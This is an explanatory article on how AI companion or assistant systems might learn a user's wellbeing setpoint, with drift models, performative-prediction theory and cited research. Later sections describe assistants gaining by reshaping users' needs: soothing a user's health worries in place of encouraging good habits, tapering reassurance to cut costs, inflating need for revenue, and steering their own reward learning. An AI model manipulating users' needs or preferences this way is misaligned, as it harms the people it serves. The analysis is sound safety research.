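# Learning a Wellbeing Setpoint When the System's Own Actions Reshape People's Needs

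## What a wellbeing setpoint is and how a system might learn one

A setpoint is the target level in a regulating process. A thermostat holds a room near 20°C, and a human body holds its core near 37°C. Some researchers want AI systems that look after people to work similarly, keeping a person's wellbeing, or the things that wellbeing depends on, close to a target level instead of pushing it as high as possible. People's own behaviour is the obvious source for learning that target. But the system also influences that behaviour, so its actions may shift the target.

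An assistant might give company and reassurance to someone who lives alone. In the first few weeks it counts how often the user asks for reassurance, which is about four times a day, and makes that its target. It checks in after a day with fewer requests and holds back after a day with more. Six months later the user asks seven times a day, and the assistant has raised its target to match. The user's life may have become harder, or the steady reassurance may have left the user less able to manage without it. The assistant can't distinguish between these explanations because it has only the count, which could reach seven either way.

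*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve their users' wellbeing, suggests that an assistant could flag repeated reassurance-seeking, or dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It could then slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. That seems sensible, but an assistant can only flag an excess if it has some idea of what is normal for that user. After six months, most of its evidence of what is normal comes from after the user started using it.

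Company is a good example because there is biological evidence that animals regulate it much as they regulate food. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, housed adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their sisters. Longer isolation led to more contact afterwards, up to a ceiling at about day five, and one hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. When the researchers used light to switch on the neurons that are active during isolation, mice that already had company sought more of it. Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, review research on how rodents and humans regulate social contact. In their account, the brain compares the contact an animal has with a setpoint, the amount that is best for it at that time, and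 drives the animal to seek contact or withdraw from it. If this behaviour keeps failing to bring contact to the setpoint, the setpoint itself shifts. Reassurance from software may not work like contact with a sister, but this account makes it plausible that the amount of company someone needs can depend on how much they have been getting.

### Holding a level, or settling for enough

A homeostatic objective is a goal of keeping a quantity near a target, where too much counts as failure as well as too little. In January 2025 Roland Pihlakas, writing with a forum user called Three Laws, published *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, which offers a simple formula for a system with several such goals:

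reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

For each need i, the system squares the gap between the target and actual level, then multiplies the result by a weight w that reflects how much the need matters. The system's score is the negative of the sum of these values, so the best possible score is zero, when every need is exactly on target.

Because the score squares each shortfall, large shortfalls lower it disproportionately. Suppose a person is three units short of company and one unit short of sleep, and both weights are 1. The score is −(9 + 1) = −10. One more unit of company would raise it to −5, while one more unit of sleep would raise it only to −9, so the system addresses company first. As the shortfall in company shrinks, so does the gain from reducing it further, and past the target each extra unit lowers the score. If a system instead maximises a weighted sum of the amounts, an extra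 unit of company adds the same to the score however much the person already has, and the system keeps supplying whichever good is easiest to supply.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, is a different way of avoiding extremes. It means accepting any outcome that reaches a threshold instead of seeking the best one. Suppose the target is four reassuring exchanges with the assistant a day, and the options are two, four and nine. A maximiser ranks nine highest. A satisficer with a threshold of four rejects two and has no preference between four and nine. Under the squared formula, the scores are −4, 0 and −25, so nine is by far the worst. Pihlakas therefore treats actively avoiding "too much" as a stricter principle than optimising less hard.

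Most writing on homeostatic agents is about the agent's own goals or body, but the same design can apply to a user's needs. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) proposes an emotionally responsive agent that deals promptly with a user's pressing concerns, works towards a long-term emotional equilibrium, and monitors the worst case so that no concern goes unmet for too long. The weights on these aims change with the user's situation.

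### The case for safety

Pihlakas's argument starts from the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and converts everything within reach into them. A homeostatic agent with a target of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and stop. Once all its needs are near their targets, it has nothing more to gain, so it rests instead of searching for improvements nobody asked for. This limits the damage a badly chosen goal can do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety, likewise argues in passing that an agent with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from each additional paperclip, which would probably prevent the catastrophe.

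Having several needs adds to the protection, because an agent that goes to extremes on one will drift off target on the others. In Pihlakas's example, twice the normal amount of food does not make up for having nothing to drink. The same applies to wellbeing, whose facets often compete, according to *Positive AI* (2023), a paper on designing AI for wellbeing. A system that promotes social contact may help someone's relationships but intrude on their freedom to spend an evening as they like, and a narrow focus on one facet can undermine that same facet. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the needs of a simple organism, such as temperature and acidity, as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise, but acknowledges that a fixed formula for combining needs reduces them to a single number. The balance Pihlakas wants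 therefore depends on the squares and the weights, and a system with badly chosen weights would still neglect some needs.

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) proposes a related design based on how often an action is repeated. Many behaviours do good when they are infrequent but cause harm when repeated too often. An office worker may have a use for five paperclips, but any more are clutter. When the agent considers an action, it looks up similar actions in a database and calculates how often it can repeat the action before the harm outweighs the good. If the database holds nothing similar, the agent asks a human for the missing figures.

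Pihlakas's last argument is that a homeostatic agent has less reason than a maximiser to resist correction. A maximiser has a reason to resist being shut down or given a new goal, because either would set back its current goal. A homeostatic agent assumes by design that its targets may change, so it has little reason to plan far ahead around the current ones. When a human gives it new targets, it starts on the bounded task of reaching them.

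Homeostatic goals give only partial protection. The score can never rise above zero but can fall without limit, so an agent facing a very large gap has a very strong incentive to close it. Pihlakas recognises that a need the agent cannot meet would take up all of its attention, because it would always be the furthest from its target, and that the agent must sometimes give such goals up. A modest goal also does not by itself prevent an agent from handing the job to another program that pursues it without restraint. These are reasons to see homeostasis as one useful property among several, and Pihlakas presents it as a starting point for further work.

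When a system learns its targets, its readiness to accept a changed target also lets the target drift. In Pihlakas's account of correction, a human changes the setpoint on purpose. A system that infers the setpoint from behaviour can also pick up changes that nobody chose. The user of the imaginary assistant, for example, never decided that seven exchanges a day would be better than four. The squared formula works equally well with either number and does not record how the number came about. Making the system keep its original target would also make it resist legitimate changes, which is the problem the design was meant to solve. Pihlakas writes that the agent should accept new targets without resisting them and, likewise, "should not be inducing the changes", but adds that the details still need working out and testing in practice.

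### Where the setpoint comes from in existing models

The most developed mathematics of this kind comes from neuroscience. Reinforcement learning is training by reward: an agent tries actions and repeats those that pay. In its standard form the designer decides what counts as a reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives the reward from the needs of a body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state H as a list of quantities such as glucose, temperature and water, and write H* for the setpoint, the ideal value of each. The "drive" D is the distance between the two:

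D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows, and with both equal to 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. If an action changes the state by an amount K, its reward is the distance it removes:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal's only need is water, with a setpoint of 10 and a current level of 6. A drink worth 3 units cuts the distance to the setpoint from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. A second identical drink raises the level to 12, which is 2 away from the setpoint, so the reward is −1. The reward for a drink therefore depends on how much water the animal already has. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the agents learn to seek water and then stop when they reach the setpoint.

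This reward looks different from the squared formula, which scores the size of the gap and not the improvement. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the difference does not matter as long as the agent discounts the future, counting each later step a little less than the one before. Let γ, a number below 1, be the discount per step, and let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive moments. Over an unending series of steps, the total discounted reward works out as

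D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting distance from the setpoint, so it maximizes reward by minimizing the bracketed term, which is the discounted sum of its future distances from the setpoint. Maximizing reward is therefore the same task as staying near the setpoint. The result fails without discounting, because an agent could then stray any distance and recover all the lost reward by returning.

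All of this takes H* as given. Evolution sets it for real animals, and a programmer sets it for simulated ones. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) criticises ordinary reinforcement learning for leaving the choice of reward to the model's designer. Its framework uses a biologically motivated reward instead, but someone still has to specify the setpoint.

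One experiment comes close to the imaginary assistant's situation. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. That agent could eat the food or pass it to its partner. It shared when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own, so that the partner's hunger counted as its own discomfort, but not when it could only see that the partner was low on energy. In another version, the agent could not observe the partner's energy directly and learned to infer it from outward signals, a stand-in for facial expressions. So an agent can learn how another is doing and act to keep it well. But this agent inferred only the partner's present state. The researchers had fixed the partner's setpoint in advance at the same value as the agent's own, and the agent's actions could not change it.

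Allostasis is regulation in which the body or mind changes its own setpoints to suit its circumstances. Most models with a moving setpoint are models of addiction. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* simulates a drug user whose reward setpoint deteriorates with continued drug use and recovers with healthier behaviour. The model draws on experiments with cocaine in rats, which suggested that the deterioration is gradual. These models describe how a supply of something can change the person who receives it, but they don't include a system that monitors the person and adjusts the supply.

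### Three things that "setpoint" can mean

"Setpoint" can refer to several quantities that can move independently. In research on happiness, it usually means the mood level that a person tends to return to after good or bad events, though how firmly people return to it is disputed. Henry and co-authors use it in this sense, building on a theory that a pleasant experience sets off a burst of enjoyment followed by a weaker and longer dip. If the experience recurs too quickly, the dips accumulate and lower the person's "hedonic set point". In their simulation, the set point rises again after the behaviour stops.

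In work on social homeostasis, the setpoint is the amount of something a person needs to feel or function well, such as hours of company or number of reassuring exchanges. "Need level" is a clearer name for it. A person's innate level is the need level they would return to without the system.

The third quantity, the estimated target, is the number the system stores as its inference about one of the other two. Setpoint drift is a change in this number caused by the system's own effect on people. In the example, the estimated target rose from four to seven. The user's need level may have risen with it, or may have stayed at four while a bad few months pushed up the count. Their usual mood could have stayed the same in either case. An assistant that tracked only mood would then detect no problem, even if the user now needed nearly twice as much reassurance to feel the same.

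What people want can also change, independently of what they need. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, whatever its cause. An adaptive preference is one shaped by the options a person has. Typically, the person comes to want less because their options are poor, as when someone with no friends nearby stops wanting to see friends.

### Reading a target from behaviour

Heating systems already learn setpoints from people. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes one called Squid, which estimates the temperature a household will choose at a given energy price. Each time someone changes the setting, Squid updates a statistical model with the new temperature and the current price, then sets the temperature according to the model's predictions. However, a changed setting may not show what people find comfortable. *Data-driven Identification of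 Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) treats every manual change in an occupied home as a sign of discomfort because about 60% of them increased energy use, but the rest may have been attempts to save money. People also adapt to the temperatures a thermostat sets while it is learning from them. Earlier experiments had found that they adapt fully within two hours, so the analysis excludes changes made more than two hours after the previous one.

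An assistant could use the same kinds of evidence: choices, usage and ratings. It could offer a conversation at various times and note when the user accepts. If people accept when they are below their need level and decline when they are above it, the level is where they switch from accepting to declining. It could also let the user talk as much as they like and treat the amount at which they stop as enough. Or it could ask for ratings. If a user's average rating is 6 out of 10 on days with two exchanges, 8 with four and 6 with six, a curve through the points peaks at four. The ratings method only works if the number of exchanges varies, so an assistant that settles on four a day and delivers them reliably will stop collecting the evidence that could correct it.

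The more general technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which observes a person's behaviour and infers the rewards that would make it sensible. Mineault and colleagues list its weaknesses: many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, the method relies on assumptions about how rational people are, and it has so far worked only on small problems. They add that human rewards change across life stages and social settings, so even a single person cannot be assumed to have one fixed reward function.

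Usage is also a biased measure of need. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal with access to food so tasty that eating it was rewarding apart from hunger. The animal's internal state settled above its setpoint and stayed there. An observer who inferred the animal's need from how much it ate would have set the target too high, even though the need had not changed. An assistant that is unusually pleasant to talk to could overestimate people's needs in the same way if it inferred them from usage.

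How often people seek company can also be a misleading sign of how much they need. Cressy and colleagues argue that animals tolerate some variation around each social set-point without acting on it, and that experience can narrow this range. A person whose range has narrowed will seek company after smaller shortfalls, and so more often, even though the amount that suits them best hasn't changed. To a system that counts requests, this would look like a growing need.

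No published study appears to train a system on a learned setpoint for human wellbeing and then measure whether the setpoint moves. In the thermostat studies, a system learns a setpoint, but only for temperature. The homeostatic agents regulate themselves but start from a fixed setpoint, and the addiction models have a moving setpoint but no system that learns it. To estimate whether a learned wellbeing setpoint would drift, and how far, we have to combine the mathematics of prediction and influence, experiments with recommender systems and chatbots, and research on how people's needs and moods adapt.

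## How a learned target can drift without any intent to change it

Setpoint drift requires only that a person's level of need adapts to what they receive and that the need inferred from their behaviour differs from their actual need by a small, steady amount. A system can then move the need a long way by supplying the amount it has inferred.

### A small model of drift

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers make the arithmetic easy rather than describing real people. It tracks one person's need for one thing, such as company, in arbitrary units. Let s be the need level, s* the innate level and x the amount the system supplies. At each step, say a week, the need level changes by this rule:

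s(next) = s + a(x − s) + k(s* − s)

The term a(x − s) represents habituation. A person's need moves towards the amount they get, at a rate set by a. The term k(s* − s) pulls the need back towards its innate level, with strength k.

The system cannot observe s. It reads the person's behaviour, such as how many conversations they accept, and the reading is off by a constant bias b. A positive bias could arise if people seek company more strongly than they enjoy it, and a negative one if they have learned to expect little. The system takes the reading, s + b, as its estimated target and supplies exactly that amount. Since x − s is then always equal to b, the rule becomes

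s(next) = s + ab + k(s* − s)

The bias pushes the need by ab at every step, and the pull grows as the need moves away from s*. The two balance when ab = k(s − s*), so the need comes to rest at

s = s* + ab/k

With s* = 50, a = 0.2, k = 0.05 and b = 5, a person who starts at their innate level has a need of 50. The system reads this need as 55 and supplies 55, and the need rises to 51. The next reading is 56, and the need rises to 51.95. The need settles at 70, with supply at 75. It covers half of that rise in about 14 steps and nine-tenths in about 45. Supply matches the estimated target at every step, so the system never records an error.

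| Bias b | Pull k | Need level | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | settles at 70 | settles at 75 |
| 0 | 0.05 | returns to 50 | returns to 50 |
| −5 | 0.05 | settles at 30 | settles at 25 |
| 5 | 0 | rises by 1 each step, without limit | stays 5 above the need |
| 0 | 0 | stays wherever it is | matches the need |

A bias of 5 eventually moves the need by 20 because the total drift is the bias times a/k, which is 4 here. Halving the pull would double the drift. Nobody appears to have measured this ratio for company or reassurance from software, so the size of any real drift is unknown. But even a small bias can matter. In the earlier example of the assistant that counts requests for reassurance, with the same a and k and an innate level of 3.25, a bias of 0.75 requests would eventually raise the count from four a day to seven.

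Measuring the person's current need more accurately would not reveal the drift. At the start the system supplies 55 to someone who needs 50, and at the end it supplies 75 to someone who needs 70. An auditor who measured need perfectly would find an excess of 5 both times. The auditor would have to compare these figures with the person's innate level to see that both supply and need had drifted up by 20.

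When the bias is negative, the system's observations look just as orderly. The person ends up with half the company they would have needed without the system, but their behaviour fits the target of 25 exactly.

Even an unbiased system can prolong a rise in need. Suppose a hard month raises the need from 50 to 60. If supply stays at 50, habituation and the innate pull both lower the need, and half the rise is gone in between two and three steps. If the system instead matches the need, supplying 60 and then slightly less at each step, habituation no longer lowers it. Only the weak innate pull does, so the same recovery takes about 14 steps. Without that pull, the need would stay at 60 indefinitely.

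### Prediction that changes what it predicts

The system in this model makes a prediction, acts on it, and then learns from data that its action has altered, all without any goal of changing the person. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general theory of this situation. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the customer a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

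Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces that fixed distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that would arise if model θ were in use. In the drift example, θ is the target x, and D(x) gives the reading of a person who has got used to that much supply.

The map has sensitivity ε if changing the model by one unit never moves the data by more than ε units. For full distributions, Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

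The usual response to changing data is to retrain. At each round, the developer picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the expected loss ℓ(z; θ′), with data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that candidate would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only data from that model, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would have responded to every other candidate.

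An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable forecast can differ from an optimal one. A coin is biased towards heads on some tosses and tails on others, and a more confident forecast strengthens the bias. Suppose the favoured side comes up 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point of confidence raises that rate by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which exactly matches how often the favoured side comes up once the coin has responded. The optimal forecast is about 66.7%, although the favoured side then comes up only 63.3% of the time. This forecast is overconfident, but it makes the coin easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. Repeated retraining does not optimise for such gains, which matter more for systems that plan ahead.

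### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable model. It uses two properties of the loss. The number γ is the least curvature the loss has, which measures how sharply it rises as the model moves away from the best one. The number β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change by one unit. If

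ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by εβ/γ or less. Curvature pulls successive models together, while people's responses push them apart, and the condition guarantees that the curvature wins. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the guarantee fails if any one of the assumptions is dropped.

Their framework has no memory, since the data depend only on the model now in use. A person's need does depend on the past, so the drift model fits the framework only if the need has time to settle between retrainings. Suppose the system holds supply at x for that long. The need stops changing when a(x − s) = k(s − s*), which gives

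s = (ax + ks*)/(a + k) = 0.8x + 10

The system then reads this need plus the bias of 5, so

new target = 0.8 × old target + 15

Starting from 55, the target goes to 59, 62.2, 64.8 and so on towards 75. For squared loss, (y − θ)², both β and γ are 2, so the theorem requires the sensitivity ε to be below 1. Here ε = a/(a + k) = 0.8, so retraining converges.

The target would converge for almost anyone in this model, because ε = a/(a + k) is below 1 whenever there is any pull toward the person's innate level. With a very weak pull, the target would still stabilize, but very far from that level. With no pull, ε is exactly 1 and the target climbs by 5 at every retraining.

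Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the theory to populations whose current state depends on their past. They compare retraining every round with waiting for people to settle first, and prove that both reach an equilibrium under suitable conditions. In one of their examples, the next outcome depends on the last outcome and the current model, each with weight ε, and retraining converges only if the two weights add up to less than 1. In the drift model, the corresponding weights are 1 − a − k and a, which add up to 1 − k, so retraining converges for any pull k between 0 and 1. Waiting longer between updates slows the drift, but the target still ends at 75.

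### Why accuracy is no evidence of a good target

With a target of 75, the system predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. This target is performatively optimal for squared error, since no other target has zero error on the data it produces. But the loss measures only how well the target matches behaviour.

Suppose instead that someone fixed supply at 50. The person's need would stay at 50, but the system would keep measuring it as 55 and record a shortfall of 5 at every step. By the system's measure, the supply that leaves the person's need unchanged produces a persistent error, and moving to 75 removes it.

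*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that, for forecasts in general, a learner can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people react to them. Calibrated means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The result also holds for much stricter versions, in which forecasts must be right within many subgroups as well. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

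Suppose an assistant forecasts the chance that a user will want to talk tonight, and the forecast is fully self-fulfilling. If it forecasts 50%, the user wants to talk on half of all nights. That forecast is calibrated but has the largest possible squared error, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have come true every time. Calibration doesn't measure how often it is good for the user to want to talk. As Perdomo notes, someone who looked only at the data might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence.

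In the drift model, the stable target is at least the best one by the system's own loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that even this can fail. In their example people's response is z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

Once people have responded, the loss of model θ is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The only stable point is θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so θ = 0 has the highest loss of any model. Retraining still converges to it as long as ε is below γ/β.

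Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let θ range from −10 to 10. A developer who starts at θ = 10 sees data at 8 and has a loss of −30, where lower is better. The best model for those data is θ = 8, which would have a loss of −32 if the data stayed the same. But when the developer deploys it, people respond, the data move to 6.4, and the actual loss is −19.2. Each later retraining also lowers the loss on the current data but raises it once people respond, until θ reaches zero, where the loss is zero.

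Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller and colleagues show that in this example that distance is as large as the one from zero to the edge of the permitted range, so the guarantee rules out nothing. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own views repeated and learn little about whether those views make sense elsewhere.

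### What the results of 2026 change

Most of the early theory covered only weak feedback. Several papers from 2026 show that learning systems can settle under much stronger feedback.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study "no-regret" algorithms, a large family that includes common forms of gradient descent. Over a long run, such an algorithm does about as well on average as the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that a random choice among the models it has produced is performatively stable, however strongly or abruptly people respond. A version of the result also covers people whose behaviour depends on the whole history of models.

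In one of their examples, the outcome drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the model's value exceeds 1/2. A model retrained on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while one retrained on the full history settles near 1/2, which is also the optimal value here. Such jumps are common in practice because institutions often act when a score crosses a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is low.

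The guarantee compares the models "in hindsight", which means on the data that actually arose, not on the data that would have arisen under a different model. For the person in the drift model, a target of 50 would not have fitted that data, because their need had already risen to 70.

Suppose a person has no innate pull and a bias of 5, and the system can supply at most 100. The target rises by 5 at each retraining until it reaches 100. The person's need settles there too. The system then measures the need as 105, but the best target it can choose is still 100. This outcome is stable, even though the system has pushed the need as high as it can. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can have the highest possible loss, and they leave open when stable and optimal solutions coincide.

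*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, shows how to reach a stable mixture with far fewer deployed models. The method is meant for companies that collect plenty of data but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The researchers also prove that when εβ/γ is at most 1, a developer can average the models in such a mixture into a single stable one. Reaching stability with fewer deployments saves the developer time and money, and it would also bring the person in the drift model to 75 sooner.

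Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies almost exactly the recursion in the drift model. He assumes that outcomes have a part that does not depend on the model, the "stable signal", and a part that grows with the model's prediction. His example is a video platform, where watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it. He proves that retraining can recover the direction of the stable signal even when the platform's influence is much stronger than that signal, if the developer penalises large predictions or rescales them at each round.

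For ranking videos, direction is enough, because it preserves the order. A setpoint is a level, and the level does not survive. Adding Hardt's penalty, with strength δ, to the drift model gives

new target = (0.8 × old target + 15)/(1 + δ)

which comes to rest at 15/(0.2 + δ). With no penalty this is 75, with δ = 0.05 it is 60, and with δ = 0.1 it is 50. A penalty of 0.1 would keep the person at their innate level, but the designer could choose it only by already knowing what that level was.

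Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from two retrainings. In the example, the first three targets are 55, 59 and 62.2. The second change is 0.8 times the first, so the feedback strength is 0.8, and the constant part is 59 − 0.8 × 55 = 15. A system could therefore detect that it is moving its own target before the target settles. Hardt suggests that a developer could then set the target directly to the stable point.

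But the three numbers are not enough to tell whether the movement is harmful. The constant 15 combines the innate level with the bias, and it equals both 0.2 × 50 + 5 and 0.2 × 75 + 0. A person with an innate level of 75 and no bias, who started with a need of 55, would produce the same sequence of targets, and for that person the rise to 75 is a recovery. A reading from before the system had any influence could distinguish the two cases, if the person was then at their innate level and the bias was the same. The first reading of 55 would then mean that s* + b = 55, and together with 0.2s* + b = 15 this gives s* = 50 and b = 5.

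### What the model leaves out

The model holds the innate level fixed, but people's needs also change for reasons unrelated to the system. If a bereavement raised the innate level from 50 to 60, the need would settle at 80 and the supply at 85. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) analyse data that partly respond to the model and partly change for outside reasons. A larger outside share weakens the feedback, so retraining can tolerate a higher ε. If at least half of the data always come from outside, the limit on ε doubles. But the outside changes also keep moving the stable point, and the learner's losses from following it can grow with the distance it moves. Lee and Zrnic judge a learner by how well it tracks this moving point. In the bereavement example, that point is a supply of 85, which reflects both the person's new circumstances and the system's own effect.

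The system in the model also sees every response it needs, whereas a real assistant sees a user's responses only to the conversations it offers. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining can fail to reach stability when the learner sees outcomes only for cases that pass a threshold. The paper's method sets limits on what the missing outcomes could have been and trains against those limits, which brings the learner to within a bounded distance of the stable model. That distance shrinks as more outcomes become visible.

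One person's drift can also be many times another's. Suppose Ana has the values used so far, with an innate level of 50, and her need settles at 70. Ben has an innate level of 60 and the same bias of 5, but he habituates slowly (a = 0.05) and has a strong pull (k = 0.2), so his need settles at 61.25. Without the system, Ben would need more company than Ana, but the system ends up giving him less. Hardt's analysis allows for such differences, and he notes that with them the stable point need not point in the same direction as the stable signal. The system can therefore get even the ranking of people by need wrong, which his main result might seem to rule out.

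Differences between old and new users cause a further problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on a sample of people works for a wider population when either group may respond to its predictions. They find a trade-off between changing people and learning about them, and illustrate it with German records on job seekers. The more people a job centre assigns to training based on the model's predictions, the weaker the guarantees about how well the model will work for everyone. In the worst case, the predictions appear to hold in the sample but fail in the population.

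A wellbeing system that learned a target of 75 from long-standing users would make a large error with a new user who needed 50. But if it kept supplying 75, the new user's need would rise to 70 and the error would nearly disappear. The developer might conclude that the system had just needed time to adapt to the user.

Needs can also interact. Suppose one system supplies both company and reassurance, and each target alone follows the rule above and would settle at 75. Now suppose that each unit of company also adds 0.3 to the next target for reassurance, and vice versa. If both targets start at 55, they rise to 75.5, then 98, then 123, and keep rising. A developer who tested one need at a time would find nothing wrong, because each target is stable without the link.

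With many needs, even finding a stable set of targets may be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ rises slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem. The result holds even for squared loss and linear responses. Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures avoid this difficulty, but a person might then get a different amount of company each time the system drew a new model.

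Finally, the bias in the model stays constant, the person has no other source of company, and nobody objects to the rising target. A user or a designer could stop the climb by capping supply. With a cap of 60, the need would settle at 58, which is much closer to the innate level than 70 is. The system would then read the need as 63 and report at every step that the person was getting too little.

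## When a system gains by changing what people need

A homeostatic objective scores the gap between what a person has and what they need. A system can close that gap by giving the person more or by getting them to need less, and the score is the same either way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied while still eating badly.

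In the drift model so far, the system gained nothing by moving the person's need. The drift happened because the system followed a slightly wrong reading, and an accurate one would have stopped it. When the objective rewards a change in need, accurate readings do not stop the drift, and a system that plans better moves people further.

### What a small cost does

In the same drift model, with a = 0.2, k = 0.05 and an innate level of 50, the system now reads the person's need s without error. If its loss is only the squared gap, (s − x)², it supplies exactly what the person needs, so the loss is zero and the need stays at 50. A person who needed 10 and got 10 would also produce zero loss at that step, but their need would then climb back towards 50. To hold it at 10, the system would have to supply nothing, which would leave a permanent gap of 10. The pull towards the innate level protects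 the person here, since the objective itself does not favour a need of 50 over a need of 10.

Now suppose each unit of supply costs the system 10, perhaps in computing or staff time. The loss at each step becomes

(s − x)² + 10x

Full provision, with need and supply both at 50, gives a loss of 500 per step. For any given need s, the loss is lowest at x = s − 5, where a slight increase in supply would add as much to the loss as it removed. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore always supplies 5 less than the person needs. The person gets used to this, just as they would if the readings had a bias of −5, and their need settles at 30 with supply at 25. The loss is then 25 + 250 = 275 per step.

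A system that plans further ahead also counts what it will save later if the person needs less. If it holds supply at x until the need settles, the need will be 0.8x + 10, and the loss per step is

(10 − 0.2x)² + 10x = 100 + 6x + 0.04x²

This rises with x, so the best supply is zero. The need then falls to 10 and the loss falls to 100. All of that loss comes from a person needing 10 and getting nothing. Even a cost of 4 per unit would produce this result.

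The table shows where need and supply settle when a system plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step of its plan, and then plans again.

| System | Need level | Supply | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always supplies the full need | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Plans 1 step ahead | 30 | 25 | 275 |
| Plans 2 steps ahead | 26 | 20 | 236 |
| Plans 5 steps ahead | 15.2 | 6.5 | 140 |
| Plans 7 or more steps ahead | 10 | 0 | 100 |

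If the system cuts supply to zero all at once, it incurs a loss of 2,500 on the first step, and its total loss falls below that of full provision only at the 18th. It loses less by tapering. If it keeps supply 25 below the need until supply reaches zero, its total loss falls below that of full provision at the 14th step. An observer might take this taper for careful weaning.

Someone who learns to manage with less reassurance may be better off, and a good therapist often aims for that. But the loss function has no term that distinguishes becoming more confident from giving up on asking, so the system would taper its reassurance the same way in both cases.

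The direction of the incentive depends on who pays. If the company earns 10 for each unit supplied, through advertising for example, the loss is (s − x)² − 10x. A system that looks one step ahead then supplies 5 units more than the person needs, and need settles at 70 and supply at 75, as they did with the biased readings. A system that plans for the long run would raise the need to 150 if supply had no limit.

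### When the system can steer what it learns

In these examples, the target the system ends up with (50, 30 or 10) depends on its own policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in general, for agents that act on a reward function while still learning it. It treats a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given a complete history of actions and observations.

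The paper's running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is assumed to be easier to succeed in.

Suppose the parents agree, and the child just doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable, because the reward function depends only on the environment μ, which the agent can find out about but not alter:

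P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | history), summed over possible environments μ

Now suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. This learning process is riggable, meaning the reward function the agent can expect to learn depends on its own policy. In an unriggable process, that expectation is the same for every policy.

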